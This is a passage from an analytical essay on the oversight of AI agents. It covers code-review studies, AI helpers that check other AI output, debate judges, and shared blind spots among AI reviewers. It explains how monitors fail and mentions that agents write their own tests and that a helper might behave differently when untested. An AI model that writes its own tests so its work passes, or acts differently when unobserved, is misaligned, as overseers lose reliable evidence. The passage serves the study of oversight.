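Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks makes people read less of the original work. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time uses whichever evidence is quickest to check, and seeing that the tests passed takes much less time than reading the code. Each new check gives her another quick signal but no more time. Eventually, they argue, the team comes to expect reviewers to look at signals, and reviewers become less familiar with the code, which reduces their capacity to check it even if nobody leaves.

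In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted faults. Some reviews started from scratch, and others started from a review written by GPT-4. Reviewers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total. Those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, and mostly looked at the code GPT-4 had commented on.

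GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers working alone typically found 50%, and so did developers who had GPT-4's review. If the developers with the review had searched as well as those working alone, and their findings had overlapped with GPT-4's only by chance, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71). GPT-4's findings seem to have replaced some of their own. They did report more faults in total, but the extra ones were minor, and the review saved them no time.

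Some developers received a review that correctly named every planted fault. They thought a machine had written it and kept nearly all of its points, so reviewers will use a good critique. But the developers still took as long as everyone else, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

In cervical screening, by contrast, readers caught more abnormal slides even though they spent 31 seconds on each slide instead of 175 and almost certainly examined less of it unaided. The difference is probably due to how good the machine was at the task. The screening system was better than the readers at finding abnormal slides, so they gained by looking where it pointed. GPT-4 was slightly worse than the developers at finding planted faults, so the faults they missed in their own search cancelled out the ones they found through its review. Current models find many more bugs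 than GPT-4 did, so developers who follow them should miss fewer, except for the kinds of bug the models can't detect.

Automated checks may also free people to read for different things. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into verifying that a change solved the right problem. Some interviewees attributed this to AI reviewers having already dealt with the small faults. These are people's impressions, and they don't measure what people actually read. Half of the developers also said code review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code, which will matter if reviewing is the only practice they get.

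Romanchuk and Bondar are therefore right that help can displace reading, but displaced reading isn't always a loss. A company could measure the effect by hiding the results of automated checks from a random half of its reviewers, then comparing how long each group has the code open and how many planted bugs each finds. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's review only after they have written their own, which protects their independent search. In the cytology experiment, that arrangement gave the highest sensitivity and took the most time.

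### Who checks the helper?

If the overseer can't keep up with an AI agent, she may not be able to keep up with a helper that reads everything the agent produces. The worry can be set out in steps:

1. The overseer can't check the agent's work herself as fast as it arrives.
2. She therefore accepts or rejects work on the strength of a helper's reports.
3. This is safe only if she has good reason to believe those reports.
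4. To check a report against the work, she would have to do the reading that she has no time for.
5. If she uses a second helper to check the first, she needs good reason to believe the second.

The plausible argument that assistance only moves the problem from the agent to the helper, then to the helper's helper, depends on the assumption that an overseer must check each report to have good reason to believe it. People don't treat other instruments this way. A nurse trusts a thermometer without measuring each patient's temperature a second way, because someone has tested it at temperatures they already knew.

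An overseer can test a helper on cases with known answers. As with the auditor's 59 payments, a helper that flags all of 59 known bad items very probably misses fewer than 5% of similar items, and the test takes no longer when the agent speeds up. The cytology trial did this when it measured how well the system worked alone. Relying on such a test assumes that real cases resemble the test cases and that the helper works the same way when nobody is testing it. The test also includes only flaws that people have managed to find, so a helper could pass it and still miss every flaw that is too subtle for people, which may be the flaws the overseer most needs help with.

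An overseer can also use a helper that is simpler than the system it checks. Ding and colleagues cite FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores each one. The overseer can trust the score without understanding how the model came up with the program. This works only if a simple test can capture what people want. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents now often write the tests along with the code, in which case the tests aren't independent evidence. The overseer then has to check both the code and whether the tests capture what she meant.

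A smaller AI model may cost less to run, but its reasoning is no simpler for people to inspect, and it may be easier to mislead. When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models weaker than the debaters, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker systems oversaw stronger ones in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

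The remaining option is to use several helpers and compare their findings. If three helpers each miss 10% of flaws, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each helper's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about 5% of flaws, fifty times as many, and adding more helpers of the same kind will hardly lower that figure.

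AI reviewers share some blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on code with two kinds of bug. Shared errors weren't a problem on textbook mistakes, such as a loop that runs once too often. The other bugs broke only the conventions of a field such as insurance or finance. One function estimated interest rates between known points with a straight line when it should have used a logarithmic scale. Five separate AI reviews of it all raised a different, minor point and declared the code correct. Using models from different developers helped with some bugs but not others, and detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

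The panels of AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments also did better when their members differed. After panels of seven different models and personas discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. The judges did better when they voted separately than when they had to reach a consensus.

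A company can measure how much its helpers' errors overlap by planting flaws and counting how many get past more than one helper. If two helpers each miss 100 of 1,000 planted flaws and their errors are unrelated, about 10 flaws should get past both. If 60 do, the second helper catches only 40 of the 100 flaws the first missed, rather than about 90. This test measures overlap only on the kinds of flaws somebody thought to plant.

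Comparing helpers saves the overseer time because she reads only the items on which they disagree. If they all make the same mistake on an item, she doesn't read it. To find those mistakes, someone has to slowly read a random sample of the items that every helper passed, without seeing their conclusions.
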